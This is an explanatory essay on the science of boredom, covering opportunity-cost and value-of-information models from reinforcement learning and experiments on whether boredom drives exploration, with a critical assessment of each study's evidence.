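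Struk then ran a larger, pre-registered experiment with 229 students. It lasted 15 minutes, and he explicitly told students not to touch anything and used a camera hidden in a coffee mug to catch rule-breakers. He also left out the quarter of students most prone to boredom, so that ratings would have room to rise. Among the 182 students who obeyed, median boredom was 4 in the room with objects and 3 in the empty room, a fairly small but clear difference (*r* = 0.26, *p* < 0.001). More students broke the rules in the room with objects, so excluding them could have distorted the comparison, but this time the difference remained when he included everyone (*r* = 0.19).

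Struk's experiment helps answer the objection that the opportunity-cost theory has cause and effect the wrong way round. Boredom may often make the alternatives seem valuable, since someone who finds chess tedious will naturally think about what else she could be doing. But in the experiment the task was the same in both rooms and only the surroundings differed, so the alternatives must have caused at least part of the boredom.

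It is less certain that the objects increased boredom by raising the opportunity cost. Students with the forbidden objects were also more frustrated, which Struk had not predicted. He suggests the students may have assumed they ought to feel frustrated in a room full of things they couldn't touch, but they could have assumed the same about boredom. His statistical analysis indicated that the objects mainly increased boredom, which then increased frustration. But the students rated both feelings at the end, so the analysis can't establish which came first.

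Struk's results seem to conflict with those of Embrey and colleagues, whose students were more willing to do nothing at home, where there were more alternatives. The difference may be whether people could use the alternatives. Having something else to do offers a way out of boredom, as the Lego and the jigsaw did for the students who were free to use them, but seeing an alternative they can't use may only make people's present activity seem worse.

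### Effort and boredom as separate signals

Wolff and Martarelli propose that effort and boredom affect the same decision in different ways. Effort reflects the cost of an activity and motivates people to avoid further effort, while boredom reflects the activity's declining value and motivates them to do something else. On this view, a tired proofreader who is still interested should look for an easier way to check the names, while a rested but bored one might happily take on something harder.

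The two signals can also affect each other. As the list loses its value, the proofreader has less reason to put effort into it, but other activities become more tempting, so keeping her mind on it takes more effort. This could explain why easy tasks sometimes feel effortful. Wolff and Martarelli cite a study in which people who only had to watch numbers on a screen reported more effort and fatigue.

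Wolff and Martarelli use the same idea to explain some of the inconsistent results on ego depletion. Members of the control group, who simply copied a text, were probably bored. If they needed self-control to keep going, then both they and the depletion group were exerting it, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Direct evidence is limited. Wolff and Martarelli knew of only one study that had compared boredom on easier and harder versions of a self-control task, and it found that the standard Stroop task was more boring than a more demanding version. Their explanation may account for some of the failed replications, but it doesn't show that self-control uses up a supply of energy.

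Easy tasks are harder to explain with the opportunity-cost theory alone. If watching numbers leaves most of a person's mental capacity free, she can think about something else at the same time and gives up very little. Kurzban and colleagues could reply that she can't let her mind wander without missing the numbers, so even an easy task may occupy the processes she would need for anything better. Researchers could test this with the same kind of second task that would measure engagement.

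### Which alternatives count?

People can be bored when there seems to be nothing else to do. Students in Struk's empty room reported some boredom, and those in the bare laboratory often preferred mental arithmetic to sitting still. Struk's students were free to think about whatever they liked, so daydreaming was already part of their task. This makes it harder to defend the opportunity-cost theory by saying that people always have an alternative, such as daydreaming or making plans. The theory that people want a certain level of engagement explains these cases more easily, because an empty room can leave someone short of engagement even if there is nothing better to do.

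Struk's forbidden objects raise the opposite problem, because strictly speaking an option that a person can't take has no opportunity cost. But many of the students disobeyed, so the jigsaw was perhaps an option with a penalty attached. Or boredom may depend on the alternatives a person notices, whether or not she can have them. In a different experiment, people found their current task more boring when they were going to do an interesting one later, even though continuing didn't mean giving up the later one.

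At any moment a person could do countless things, and the mind can't work out the value of them all. It would have to select a few, based on what is in view, what has been rewarding before, or what the person was already hoping to do, and then compare things as different as checking names and planning dinner. Kurzban and colleagues don't specify how the mind makes this selection. Without a rule for it, a defender of their theory can explain almost any case of boredom afterwards by naming something the person would rather have been doing.

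## How can boredom be written as a calculation?

The opportunity-cost theory doesn't specify which alternatives the mind compares with the present task, or why boredom grows during a task whose rewards stay the same. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) argue that a complete theory has to answer both questions. They focus on one kind of alternative, giving up some reward now for information that will bring more reward later. This helps explain why the proofreader gets bored even though her rate of work hardly changes. By the fourth hour she has nothing left to learn from the list, and her knowledge of what else she could be doing is several hours out of date.

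### Reward plus information

The model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward. In it, an action is valuable for two reasons. One is its expected reward, given what the agent knows now. The other is its value of information, the expected gain in later rewards from what the action teaches the agent. If the proofreader checks her e-mail, she can expect little reward, because most messages are dull, but one of them might change what she does with the rest of the afternoon. Adding the two gives the action's total value:

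*Total*(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *VOI*(*a*)

where *a* is the action, *Q* is its expected reward and *VOI* is its value of information. All of these also depend on the agent's situation, omitted here to keep the formulas short.

Information is worth something only if it changes what the agent does and the agent gets a chance to use it. Agrawal and colleagues call the improvement in the agent's choices the gain, and the number of times it will benefit from the improvement the need. Someone who discovers a better café on her last day in a city has learned something that would have improved her choices, but she has no further need of it. Someone who reads a good review of the café she already visits every day gains nothing, because she would have gone there anyway. Since the information is worthless in both cases, the model multiplies the two terms:

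*VOI*(*a*) = *Gain*(*a*) × *Need*(*a*)

To calculate the gain, the agent considers each reward that the action might bring. It works out how seeing that reward would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses, and how much more the new policy would earn than the old one. It then takes the average, weighted by how likely each reward is:

*Gain*(*a*) = Σᵣ *p*(*r*) Σᵢ [π′(*i*) − π(*i*)] *q*′(*i*)

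Here *p*(*r*) is the probability that the action brings reward *r*. The agent chooses option *i* with probability π(*i*) under its old policy and π′(*i*) under the new one, and *q*′(*i*) is the option's value given the agent's updated knowledge. If no possible reward would change the policy, every difference in the square brackets is zero, so the gain is also zero.

Need counts how often the agent will face the same choice again, with the discount factor γ giving later occasions less weight:

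*Need*(*a*) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(the same choice arises *t* steps from now), for *t* = 1, 2, 3, …

If the same choice arises at every step forever, need sums to γ / (1 − γ). A discount factor of 0.9 gives a need of 9, so the infinite future counts as much as nine undiscounted choices. If the future is short and the agent doesn't discount it, need is the number of choices left.

### A steady option and a drifting one

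Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the model with two options, each representing a task. The steady option always gives a reward of 1. The drifting option's reward starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 on every trial, with equal probability, and the agent can see its current reward only by choosing it. Suppose the agent chooses the steady option from the start and stays with it.

The expected reward of the drifting option remains 0, because it is as likely to have risen as to have fallen. Choosing it therefore always means giving up the steady option's reward of 1 for an expected reward of 0. However, the range of values it might have reached widens with each unseen trial. After two unseen trials it is at −2, 0 or 2, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the agent looks and finds −2 or 0, it goes back to the steady option and has lost only the reward it gave up to look. If it finds 2,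 it switches and expects 2 instead of 1 from each later choice. The expected gain from looking is therefore 1/4 × (2 − 1) = 1/4 for each later choice.

After four unseen trials, the drifting option has a 4/16 probability of being at 2 and a 1/16 probability of being at 4, so the gain is 4/16 × 1 + 1/16 × 3 = 7/16. After six unseen trials, the gain is 15/64 × 1 + 6/64 × 3 + 1/64 × 5 = 38/64. Looking is worthwhile when the gain multiplied by the need exceeds 1.

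| Unseen trials | Gain per later choice | Later choices needed for a look to pay | Total value of looking, if need is 3 | Total value of the steady option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A look never pays | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | More than 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 7/16 | More than about 2.3 | 1.31 | 1 |
| 6 | 38/64 | More than about 1.7 | 1.78 | 1 |

An agent with an endless future and a discount factor of 0.75 has a need of 3, so it should look after four unseen trials but not after two. Agrawal and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 in their own simulation. That makes the need 9, so by this calculation a look after two unseen trials is already worth 2.25. After 14 unseen trials the gain is greater than 1, so a look is worthwhile even if the agent has just one more choice to make.

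Once the agent has looked, it knows the drifting option's current value exactly. If that value is no better than the steady option's, the agent goes back to the steady option. Its uncertainty about the drifting option then grows again, and after a while it takes another look. The lower the value it found, the longer it should wait before looking again.

### What one look leaves out

These calculations assume that the agent looks once and then keeps whichever option is better, but it could switch again later. If it finds the drifting option at 2 and switches, and the option then falls to 1 and to 0, the agent would do better to return to the steady option. For a look after two unseen trials with three later choices to come, being able to switch again raises the value of the look from 12/16 to 13/16, which is still too little to justify looking. Agrawal and colleagues call their own formula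 "partly myopic" for a similar reason. It includes every later use of what the agent learns from one look, but not what the agent might learn from further looks.

Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016), in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, study a rule of the same form, which treats the current choice as the last chance to learn. They show that its estimate of the value of learning can be zero when the true value is not. This happens whenever no single result could change which option looks best.

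The two-option case has this problem after one unseen trial. The drifting option can't have risen above 1, so the gain is zero. But an agent that found it at 1 could stay with it for another trial at no expected loss, with an even chance of seeing it reach 2. If the agent can stay, the look is worth at least 1/4 for every later choice after the first. In the problems that Edwards and colleagues study, the shortcut can even lead an agent to choose an option worse than another for both immediate reward and learning.

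Some problems of this kind have an exact solution. The Gittins index gives each option a score, and an agent that always takes the option with the highest score maximizes its expected discounted reward. But the standard version only applies to options that don't change while the agent ignores them, so it doesn't cover one that drifts.

### When a task becomes boring

Agrawal and colleagues propose that boredom signals that the total value of the present task is low compared with the alternatives. The strength of the signal could then be the size of the gap:

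*Boredom* = *Total*(best alternative) − *Total*(present task)

or zero if no alternative is better. For the agent with a need of 3, boredom is zero after two unseen trials, 0.31 after four and 0.78 after six, although the steady option still pays exactly what it did at the start.

The gap can widen because the present task loses value of information as the agent masters it, or because the alternatives gain value of information as the agent's knowledge of them goes out of date. Only the alternatives change in the example, because the agent never had anything to learn from the steady option. For the proofreader, both changes probably matter. In the first half-hour she learns what sort of mistakes people make on the forms, which helps her find the rest. Later she learns nothing new, while unread messages may be piling up.

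The model also explains why tasks can be boring when they are too easy or too hard. In the number-guessing experiment by Geana and colleagues, the gain is zero both when people see the numbers in advance and when the numbers are random, because no result can improve their later guesses. The gain is above zero only when the numbers follow a learnable pattern, and people found that condition the least boring.

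Tasks that are much too hard or very easy may also bring less reward. People seldom succeed at the hard ones. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a person could often do something else during a very easy task, so doing only the easy task brings less reward than doing both. They use these ideas to translate Westgate and Wilson's model into their own terms. A task without meaning has a low expected reward because it doesn't serve the person's goals, and a task that demands too much or too little attention has a low total value for the reasons just given.

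It is less clear whether boredom is supposed to track total value or only the value of information. Agrawal and colleagues also write that boredom signals the value of exploration, which isn't quite the same. Suppose the proofreader's employer doubles her pay for each mistake she finds. The list is worth more to her, but she learns no more from it. She should be less bored if boredom tracks total value, and as bored as before if it tracks only information. Wolff, Özay-Otgonbayar and colleagues, in *Effort and boredom shape our experience of time*, describe boredom as a meter that shows when an activity yields too little information or reward, which is closer to total value.

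The need term creates another difficulty. Agrawal and colleagues simulated agents in games of two or ten choices, with a discount factor of 0.5, and the agents explored more in the longer games. In the short game the single later choice counts as 0.5, while the nine later choices in the long game add up to almost 1. Taken literally, this implies that the urge to explore should fade towards the end of any session, because there is less time to use what one finds, but it doesn't usually seem to fade in the last hour of a dull shift. A defender of the model could reply that what the proofreader learns about her other options today will still be useful tomorrow. Agrawal and colleagues say that the value of information depends on what different episodes and tasks have in common. But then the strength of the signal depends on how much of a person's future one includes, and the model has no general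 rule for choosing that.

### The upper-confidence-bound rule

Calculating the gain means imagining every result an action might have and every change of policy that might follow, which is rarely practical. Agrawal and colleagues mention a much cheaper approximation, the upper-confidence-bound rule. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, give each option a score made up of its average reward so far and a bonus that is larger for options the agent has seldom tried. The agent always picks the highest score:

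*Score*(*j*) = *x̄*ⱼ + √(2 ln *n* / *n*ⱼ)

where *x̄*ⱼ is the average reward from option *j*, *n*ⱼ is the number of times the agent has chosen it, and *n* is the total number of choices so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

After 100 choices, an option the agent has tried 10 times has a bonus of 0.96, and one it has tried 90 times has a bonus of 0.32. If the agent chose only the second option for another 900 choices, the bonuses would be 1.18 and 0.12. A neglected option therefore becomes more attractive while the agent stays with its favourite, much as boredom grows in the model of Agrawal and colleagues.

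Auer and colleagues also prove that their rule limits regret, the reward an agent can expect to lose by not always choosing the best option. Under the rule, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices the agent makes. If an agent instead explores at random at a constant rate, its regret grows in direct proportion to that number, because it never stops trying options that it has good reason to think are bad.

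But Auer and colleagues assume that each option's average reward is fixed. Their bonus accounts for the possibility that the agent's first few tries were unlucky, but not that the option has changed since. As evidence builds up, the agent returns to poor options less and less often. This would be a mistake with the drifting option, which could overtake the steady one at any time.

The rule also has no term for need, so an agent might try a neglected option on its last choice, when it can no longer use what it learns. The bonus depends only on how often the agent has tried an option, so it is the same for a learnable pattern as for pure noise, and the rule can't explain why people find the pattern less boring. In *Exploring replay*, Antonov and Dayan (2025) make the related criticism that simple bonuses direct an agent towards uncertain options without accounting for the long-run benefit of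 resolving the uncertainty.

### Fatigue as the value of thinking

An agent can also improve its later choices without gathering new information, by working out the consequences of what it already knows. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess has all the information she needs to find the best move, but finding it takes a lot of thought. Agrawal and colleagues call this offline processing, and propose that fatigue signals its value. Fatigue should prompt a person to stop and let her mind process what she has already learned, whereas boredom should prompt her to look for new information.

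Their example of offline processing is replay. When a rat rests, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, fire in sequences that match routes through its surroundings. In the model, each replayed step updates the agent's estimate of how good an action is. As with exploration, the benefit is the gain multiplied by the need. But need now includes the choice the agent is about to make, because thinking can improve that choice, while exploring can only improve later ones.

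Replay takes time, and meanwhile the agent has to wait for its rewards. If *V* is the discounted reward the agent expects under its present policy, and *d* is the discount for the short delay, then

*Net value of replay* = *d* × *Gain* × *Need* − (1 − *d*) × *V*

The agent should replay when this is positive and act when it is negative. The discount *d* is γ to the power τ, where τ is the time a replayed step takes divided by the time a real step takes. Agrawal and colleagues estimate τ at 0.04 for rats, because replay covers about 1,000 centimetres a second and a rat runs at about 40 centimetres a second. With γ at 0.9, *d* is about 0.996, so the delay from each replayed step reduces the agent's expected future reward by about 0.4%. If that reward is 10, the step is worth replaying when it adds more than about 0.04.

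Agrawal and colleagues simulated agents learning to find a reward in a maze. The agents didn't replay on the first attempt because they had no reward to learn from. They then replayed extensively until they knew the maze well. They replayed less in a smaller maze. The model therefore predicts that fatigue is greatest while a task still takes deliberate thought and disappears when the task becomes automatic. Boredom should replace fatigue at about that point, because the agent has little left to learn from a task it has mastered.

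The two signals aren't always separate. In another simulation, an agent had to choose between the two ends of a T-shaped maze, with rewards of 1 and 5 that changed places at random every five trials. The value of information at each end grew with the number of trials *N* since the agent's last visit:

*VOI* = *U* (1 − e⁻ᵏᴺ)

where *U* is its maximum and *k* is the rate at which the agent expects things to change. The agent used replay to plan its visits to the end it was less sure about, so it was thinking in order to explore. Agrawal and colleagues are unsure which feeling should accompany this, and suggest mind-wandering as a possibility.

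Of the three values of *k* they tried, the middle one, 0.05, earned the most reward. At that rate, the value of information recovers only about a fifth of its maximum in the five trials after a visit. With *k* at 0 it never recovers, and with *k* at 0.5 it recovers to 92% in the same time. A signal like this can evidently be too strong as well as too weak, even in a world that keeps changing.

### What the calculation leaves open

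The calculation starts from rewards that Agrawal and colleagues chose, such as a value of 1 for the steady option. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning doesn't explain why a task such as copying out references should be worth so little to people. The opportunity to learn accounts for some of what people value, but in this model learning matters only because it leads to more reward. The rewards also stay fixed, so boredom changes what the agent does but not what it is trying to obtain.

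The model also doesn't explain why boredom is unpleasant. An agent could compare two totals and switch tasks without feeling anything. Boredom may signal what the agent loses by staying with its present task, but that alone can't explain why it feels bad, because curiosity also reflects the value of exploring and is usually pleasant. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether boredom and curiosity are simply mirror images.

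It is also uncertain whether brains calculate anything like this. Antonov and Dayan note that little is known about how the brain generates exploratory choices. They consider a known option that succeeds with a probability of 0.51 and an unknown one whose expected probability is 0.50. To decide whether the unknown option is worth trying, an agent has to consider what it would believe after a success or a failure, what it would then choose, and how each later outcome would change its beliefs and choices again. The number of possibilities grows exponentially, so they have their agent look only a few steps ahead and use replay to update the most useful steps first. Agrawal and colleagues likewise expect that real agents may need to approximate.

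Researchers use similar sums to describe people's choices. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* models choices among three options by adding immediate and future expected value, which gives new options a bonus that shrinks as people try them. But even a good fit would show only that people choose roughly as if they were adding the two values, because a rule that needs less computation could produce much the same choices if it also included a shrinking bonus.

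Evidence about replay offers some support for the account of fatigue. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more strongly when planning was more useful. But after learning the result, they replayed paths they had recently visited less often, which suggests that this replay was preserving memories. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* presents a model that reproduces existing findings without assuming that replay serves to improve behaviour. If that model is right, Agrawal and colleagues would need a different kind of offline processing to explain fatigue. Their account of boredom would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on replay.

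People's reports don't separate boredom from fatigue as neatly as the model does. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study in which a boring task raised ratings of fatigue more than an effortful task did. They suggest that the rating scale, which ran from "fatigued" to "energized", may have been misleading, or that the bored participants tired because their minds wandered. Either is possible, but both explanations came after the result. A more demanding test of the boredom model would vary gain and need separately. Experimenters could tell people how often an unseen option changes and how many choices they have left, then see whether boredom and exploration rise together as the formula predicts.

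## Does boredom make people explore?

If boredom signals the value of exploring, people should explore more when they are bored. Some experiments make a task duller and record whether people leave it. This usually changes more than boredom, because a duller task also offers less to learn and takes less effort. Other studies compare people who report different amounts of boredom, which can't show that boredom caused their behavior.

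### Leaving a game that pays well

Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, ran three experiments with Princeton students. In the first, 25 students played 24 rounds of the number-guessing game, with 30 guesses per round, and earned more points for closer guesses. They rated their boredom every few guesses. Geana (2015), in *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration*, gives the average ratings as 80 when the students saw each number in advance, 63 when the numbers were random, and 41 when there was a pattern to learn. In the random rounds, boredom started near the level of the rounds with a pattern and rose towards the level of the rounds where students saw each number in advance, presumably because they needed several guesses to notice that there was no pattern.

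By the end of a learnable game, students had worked out the average and had little left to learn, yet they still reported less boredom than when they saw the numbers in advance. This fits the information theory less well. Geana suggests this is because students adjusted the rating slider only a little at a time. Making an uncertain guess may also be more engaging than copying a number.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Games were less boring when students' guesses improved more. This improvement explained 26% of the variation in boredom in the 2016 paper but 58% in the thesis, which describes the same experiment. Both figures come from averages over groups of games, and averaging tends to make a relationship look stronger. The 2016 paper gives no standardised effect sizes for the differences between conditions, and some of its statistics don't match the stated samples. For example, one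 test in the second experiment implies 24 participants, but the paper lists 20.

In that second experiment, students could press a button at any time to end a game and start another. A game could last up to 100 guesses, and the session took about 50 minutes however many games they played. They received $12 plus a bonus of up to $7 for accuracy. Students could earn the most by staying in any game that showed the numbers in advance, because every guess could be perfect, but nobody stayed to the end of one. They spent the longest in the learnable games, with no reliable difference between the other two types. Geana estimates that leaving the games that showed the numbers cost them about $1 to $2.

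This is hard to explain with a model in which information is valuable only because it leads to more reward, since no later game could give more reward than a perfect one. Geana and colleagues suggest that people have a general bias towards exploring, which is usually useful outside the laboratory. The students may instead have found the easy games so unpleasant that they gave up reward to escape them. The experiment didn't measure boredom, so the evidence that boredom drove them away is that the same kinds of game had bored the first group. The computer also picked the next game at random, so the experiment shows that people leave uninformative tasks, but not that they search for anything in particular.

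Another experiment in Geana's thesis made leaving worthwhile. Twenty people controlled an archer who faced seven waves of up to 35 attackers, with only 150 arrows in total. The average position of each wave helped predict where a final opponent would appear, and hitting that opponent with a single shot was worth 30 points. Players left the early waves sooner than the later ones, when a new wave would add less information about the final opponent's position. People can evidently explore roughly in line with the value of information. But the experiment didn't measure boredom, so it doesn't show that boredom guided them.

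### A better task later

The third experiment by Geana and colleagues measured boredom and exploration. Forty students spent 20 minutes choosing between pairs of virtual slot machines. In each game they first saw three payouts from one machine and one from the other, and then made one or six choices of their own. Choosing the less familiar machine counted as exploration. The students knew that afterwards they would watch an interesting video, count the words in an article on mathematical typography, play a simple colour-matching game, or play more slot machines. The experimenters assigned these tasks at random.

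Students expecting the video found the slot machines more boring than those expecting to count words. Because students were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that a better prospect can cause boredom with the present task. The link between boredom and exploration is only a correlation. Students who were more bored explored more in the games with six choices, where the reported statistic corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39. In the games with one choice, where there was no later choice to improve, the correlation was about 0.23 and not statistically significant.

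Geana and colleagues take this difference as a sign that boredom increases exploration when the information can be used. But with about 35 people in the analysis, two correlations this close could easily reflect the same underlying relationship. Bored students also chose more randomly, perhaps because they had stopped paying attention. Their stronger preference for the less familiar machine is harder to explain by inattention.

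The later task had no bearing on which slot machine was better, so if looking forward to the video made students explore more, they were letting a general sense that something better was available affect an unrelated choice. It would be as if the proofreader became more willing to try a new way of sorting her list because she was looking forward to a party. Geana and colleagues favour this interpretation, but they don't report whether the group expecting the video explored more than the group expecting to count words, which would have tested whether the expectation caused the exploration.

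### Choosing variety, even when it is unpleasant

In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* (Seiler, Dan and colleagues, 2022), participants pressed one of two buttons hundreds of times, with no reward for either. In one version, one button always showed the same picture, and the other showed one of 449 pictures of ordinary objects. Another version used spoken words. After a few dozen presses, people chose the varied button about 80% of the time. The preference appeared in two laboratory groups, of 49 and 53 people, and was weaker in a group of 40 people online.

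Another 148 people chose between sets of pictures of different sizes. They avoided the smaller set more strongly when the sets contained 1 and 8 pictures than when they contained 8 and 64, although the larger set had eight times as many pictures in both pairs. The full sets have entropies of 0, 3 and 6 bits, so the difference is 3 bits in each pair. But people made only 100 choices per pair, and someone who drew 50 pictures from the set of 64 would experience at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, and less if any pictures repeated. Seiler and colleagues found that the entropy people had experienced was a major predictor of their next choice.

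This seems at odds with the number-guessing results, where random sequences were fairly boring. One difference is that viewers can recognise something in a new picture even if nobody could have predicted it, whereas guessers learn almost nothing from another random number. Whether something counts as information therefore depends on the task as well as on how unpredictable it is.

Curiosity could also make people prefer variety. Seiler and colleagues therefore asked participants how pleasant and how arousing the task was, and compared the answers with ratings of imagined boredom and imagined curiosity. Participants rated the task as unpleasant and low in arousal, like imagined boredom. People who were more bored avoided the repetitive button more, with correlations of 0.30 in the first laboratory group and 0.32 in the second. Although participants could avoid the button, average boredom across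 201 participants still rose from 35% before the task to 91% afterwards.

People may also explore without being bored. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that people searching for money kept going off to unfamiliar places even when this didn't help them. They model this as a pull towards novelty that depends on how optimistic people are about finding a larger reward. Measuring only how much people explore therefore doesn't show whether they are escaping boredom or attracted by something new.

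Bench and Lench tried to separate the two by making the new option unpleasant. *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences* (Dolan, 2025) describes their three experiments. In the first, 55 students looked at the same neutral pictures several times and then chose between similar pictures and a new set showing things like cockroaches and dirty dishes. More than half chose the unpleasant set, and students who were more bored were more likely to choose it.

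The second experiment is better evidence that boredom causes exploration. Bench and Lench randomly assigned 150 people either to see neutral pictures repeatedly for about 12 minutes, or to see them only briefly or not at all. Everyone then chose between a new neutral set and a new unpleasant set. The bored group chose the unpleasant set more often and reported a stronger desire for novelty. But they had also seen many more neutral pictures, so they may have been tired of neutral pictures in particular. They may also have reported a desire for novelty to justify their choice.

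In the third experiment, 145 people looked at either pleasant or unpleasant pictures until they were moderately bored. They then chose among four new sets, which were more pleasant, more unpleasant, neutral, or similar to the first. More than 70% chose a different kind of set, but random choice would have produced 75%, because three of the four sets were different. The direction of the choices is more informative. People bored by pleasant pictures often moved towards unpleasant ones, and people bored by unpleasant pictures tended to move towards pleasant ones.

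This suggests that boredom pushes people toward something that feels different from what they are doing now, and whether it is better seems to matter less. Seiler and Dan cite several studies in which bored people even gave themselves electric shocks. A signal like this would get someone to stop a repetitive activity, but it wouldn't help them choose well among the alternatives.

### When switching makes people more bored

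None of Bench and Lench's experiments tested whether the new pictures relieved boredom. Tam and Inzlicht (2024) examined this with videos in *Fast-Forward to Boredom*. They first gave 140 people ten minutes with a set of dull videos and ten minutes with a set of interesting ones. People skipped to the next video a median of eight times in the dull set and four times in the interesting one. When 231 students imagined watching videos with and without the option to skip, they predicted that they would be less bored if they could skip, and 81% preferred to have the option.

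Tam and Inzlicht then compared how bored people were after periods when they could switch and after periods when they couldn't. Each person experienced both, in varying order, and rated their boredom from 1 to 7.

| Participants | What they could switch between | Boredom without switching | Boredom with switching | Size of difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 159 students | Seven short videos | 3.26 | 3.72 | 0.25 |
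| 166 students | Parts of a 50-minute video | 3.02 | 3.47 | 0.23 |
| 174 students | Anything on YouTube | 2.49 | 2.74 | 0.16 |
| 178 US adults | Seven short articles | 2.57 | 2.58 | 0.01 |
| 175 US adults | 14 videos | 2.38 | 2.40 | 0.01 |

The students were slightly more bored when they could switch, the opposite of what they had predicted. The first two experiments used videos that pilot viewers had found about equally interesting, so the content probably doesn't explain the difference. In the YouTube experiment, students chose their own videos and the effect was smaller. It disappeared in the two samples of older and more varied adults. The adults who read articles were more bored in whichever condition came second. In the first condition alone, those who could switch were somewhat more bored than those who couldn't, but Tam and Inzlicht made this comparison after seeing the results, and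 the difference was barely significant.

The last experiment also tested whether opportunity cost explains the effect. Adults reported a higher opportunity cost when they had 14 videos to choose from than when they had only one, but they were no more bored. This is evidence against a simple version of the opportunity-cost theory, although the difference in reported opportunity cost was fairly small.

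Boredom could cause exploration even if exploring sometimes makes boredom worse. A viewer who abandons each video after 20 seconds escapes the dull openings but never gets far enough into a story to become absorbed. Exploration only helps if people settle on something, and they can't judge from the urge to switch when to do that. The experiments with dull videos and repeated pictures show that boring conditions can cause people to look for something else. Whether this relieves their boredom depends on what they find and how long they stay with it.

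### Staying put and letting the mind wander

People often can't leave a boring task, and some stay even when they could leave. Martarelli and Baillifard (2024), in *Mind-wandering as an exploratory response to boredom*, propose that bored people who stay may explore in their heads. Their example is a passenger on a long train journey whose attention drifts spontaneously from her book. She notices and tries to go back to it, but she is still bored, so she looks out of the window and deliberately plans her weekend. Her boredom may disappear while she plans.

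If this is right, an experiment that records only whether people leave will underestimate how much boredom makes them explore. However, there is little direct evidence. Martarelli and Baillifard searched a large database in March 2022 and found about 6,000 entries on boredom and 1,500 on mind-wandering, but only 27 that mentioned both. They also acknowledge that boredom could cause mind-wandering or the reverse. A reader whose mind keeps wandering may get bored because she has lost track of the plot.

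In one study, people who watched a boring video came up with more unusual ideas than people who watched an interesting one. The study measured unusualness by how far apart the ideas were in meaning. But people whose minds wandered more had more creative ideas only if they had watched the interesting video. Boredom may lead people to more unusual ideas without making those ideas more useful.

The claim that boredom causes exploration also risks becoming almost impossible to refute if both leaving and staying to daydream count as exploring. Separating thoughts about new possibilities from thoughts about familiar ones would help. Martarelli and Baillifard note that people whose minds wander often think about the future and personal concerns. A passenger who works out what to buy for Saturday's dinner is making progress on a plan she already had, which is closer to switching tasks than to exploring.

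### People who are often bored

People who score high on the usual questionnaires for boredom proneness often report doing very little, though they might be expected to try more new activities if boredom pushes people to explore. Bieleke, Ripper and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?* that these scores don't capture how strongly a person wants to escape boredom.

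In an online survey, 636 people reported how prone they were to boredom, how strongly they felt they had to avoid or escape it, and what they did when bored. People who were more prone to boredom felt only a slightly stronger urge to escape it (correlation 0.18). They were much more likely to respond in ways they considered bad for them (0.59) and less likely to do something useful (−0.36). The urge to escape had small positive correlations with both useful responses (0.20) and harmful ones (0.21).

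This fits the idea that boredom prompts people to change what they're doing, while other factors, such as habits or self-control, determine what they do next. Someone prone to boredom may get the signal and still not manage to start anything worthwhile. But Bieleke and colleagues point out that some of these people may hardly feel the urge at all, perhaps because they have learned to tolerate boredom. Poor self-control could also explain much of the pattern, since earlier studies found correlations between self-control and boredom proneness of −0.61 to −0.74. Participants filled in the questionnaires only once, so the data can't separate these explanations from the possibility that people are repeatedly disappointed because their expectations are unrealistic.

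### The brain during boredom

Most brain research on boredom concerns the default mode network. *The Boredom-ADHD Nexus* explains that this network becomes less active when a task demands attention. A dull task demands little attention, so it could raise the network's activity whether or not people are bored. Gurrieri and colleagues warn against treating this activity as a neural signature of boredom, because the network is also active when people remember events from their lives or let their minds wander.

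*Boredom proneness and inattention in children with and without ADHD* summarises several of the main imaging studies. Danckert and Merrifield found that activity in the network during two boring conditions closely resembled its activity at rest. In those conditions, activity in the insula, a region that helps detect important events, tended to fall as activity in the network rose. They suggested that boredom may involve switching attention between one's own thoughts and the outside world. That fits the train passenger trying to return to her book, but also anyone else whose attention comes and goes.

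Ulrich and colleagues compared tasks that were too easy, too hard, or adjusted to each person's skill. The easy tasks, which they used to produce boredom, increased blood flow in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the left amygdala and hippocampus, regions involved in emotion and memory. Seiler and Dan suggest the amygdala activity could reflect how unpleasant boredom is. But easy tasks also require less effort, and tasks that are too hard can be boring too, so difficulty is an imperfect proxy for boredom.

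The default mode network doesn't always respond as a whole. Another study in the same summary linked the bad mood that boredom produces to more activity in one part of the network, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and less in another, the precuneus. Studies also identify boredom in different ways. Mathiak, Klasen and colleagues (2013), in *Neural networks underlying affective states in a multimodal virtual environment*, scanned 13 men while they played a shooting game, and inferred boredom from long periods without purposeful play combined with lower mood. A player who showed those signs might equally have been tired or discouraged.

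Some researchers think the insula may produce the boredom signal. *A reduced perception of sensory information is linked with elevated boredom* proposes that the brain network that includes the insula may estimate how much information a person is getting from a stimulus and trigger boredom when there is too little. But the insula responds to many kinds of important events, so its involvement in boredom doesn't show that it measures information.

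### Deciding to give up on a task

Research on how the brain weighs alternatives might identify the mechanism more directly. Shenhav and colleagues proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex is central to deciding which task deserves effort. *Meta-Analysis Reveals That Explore-Exploit Decisions are Dissociable by Activation* combined earlier imaging studies and found that activity in the anterior cingulate, the anterior insula and part of the lateral prefrontal cortex differed between choices to explore and choices to exploit. The insula appears in research on both exploration and boredom, but the meta-analysis didn't examine boredom, and two states can involve the same region without one causing the other.

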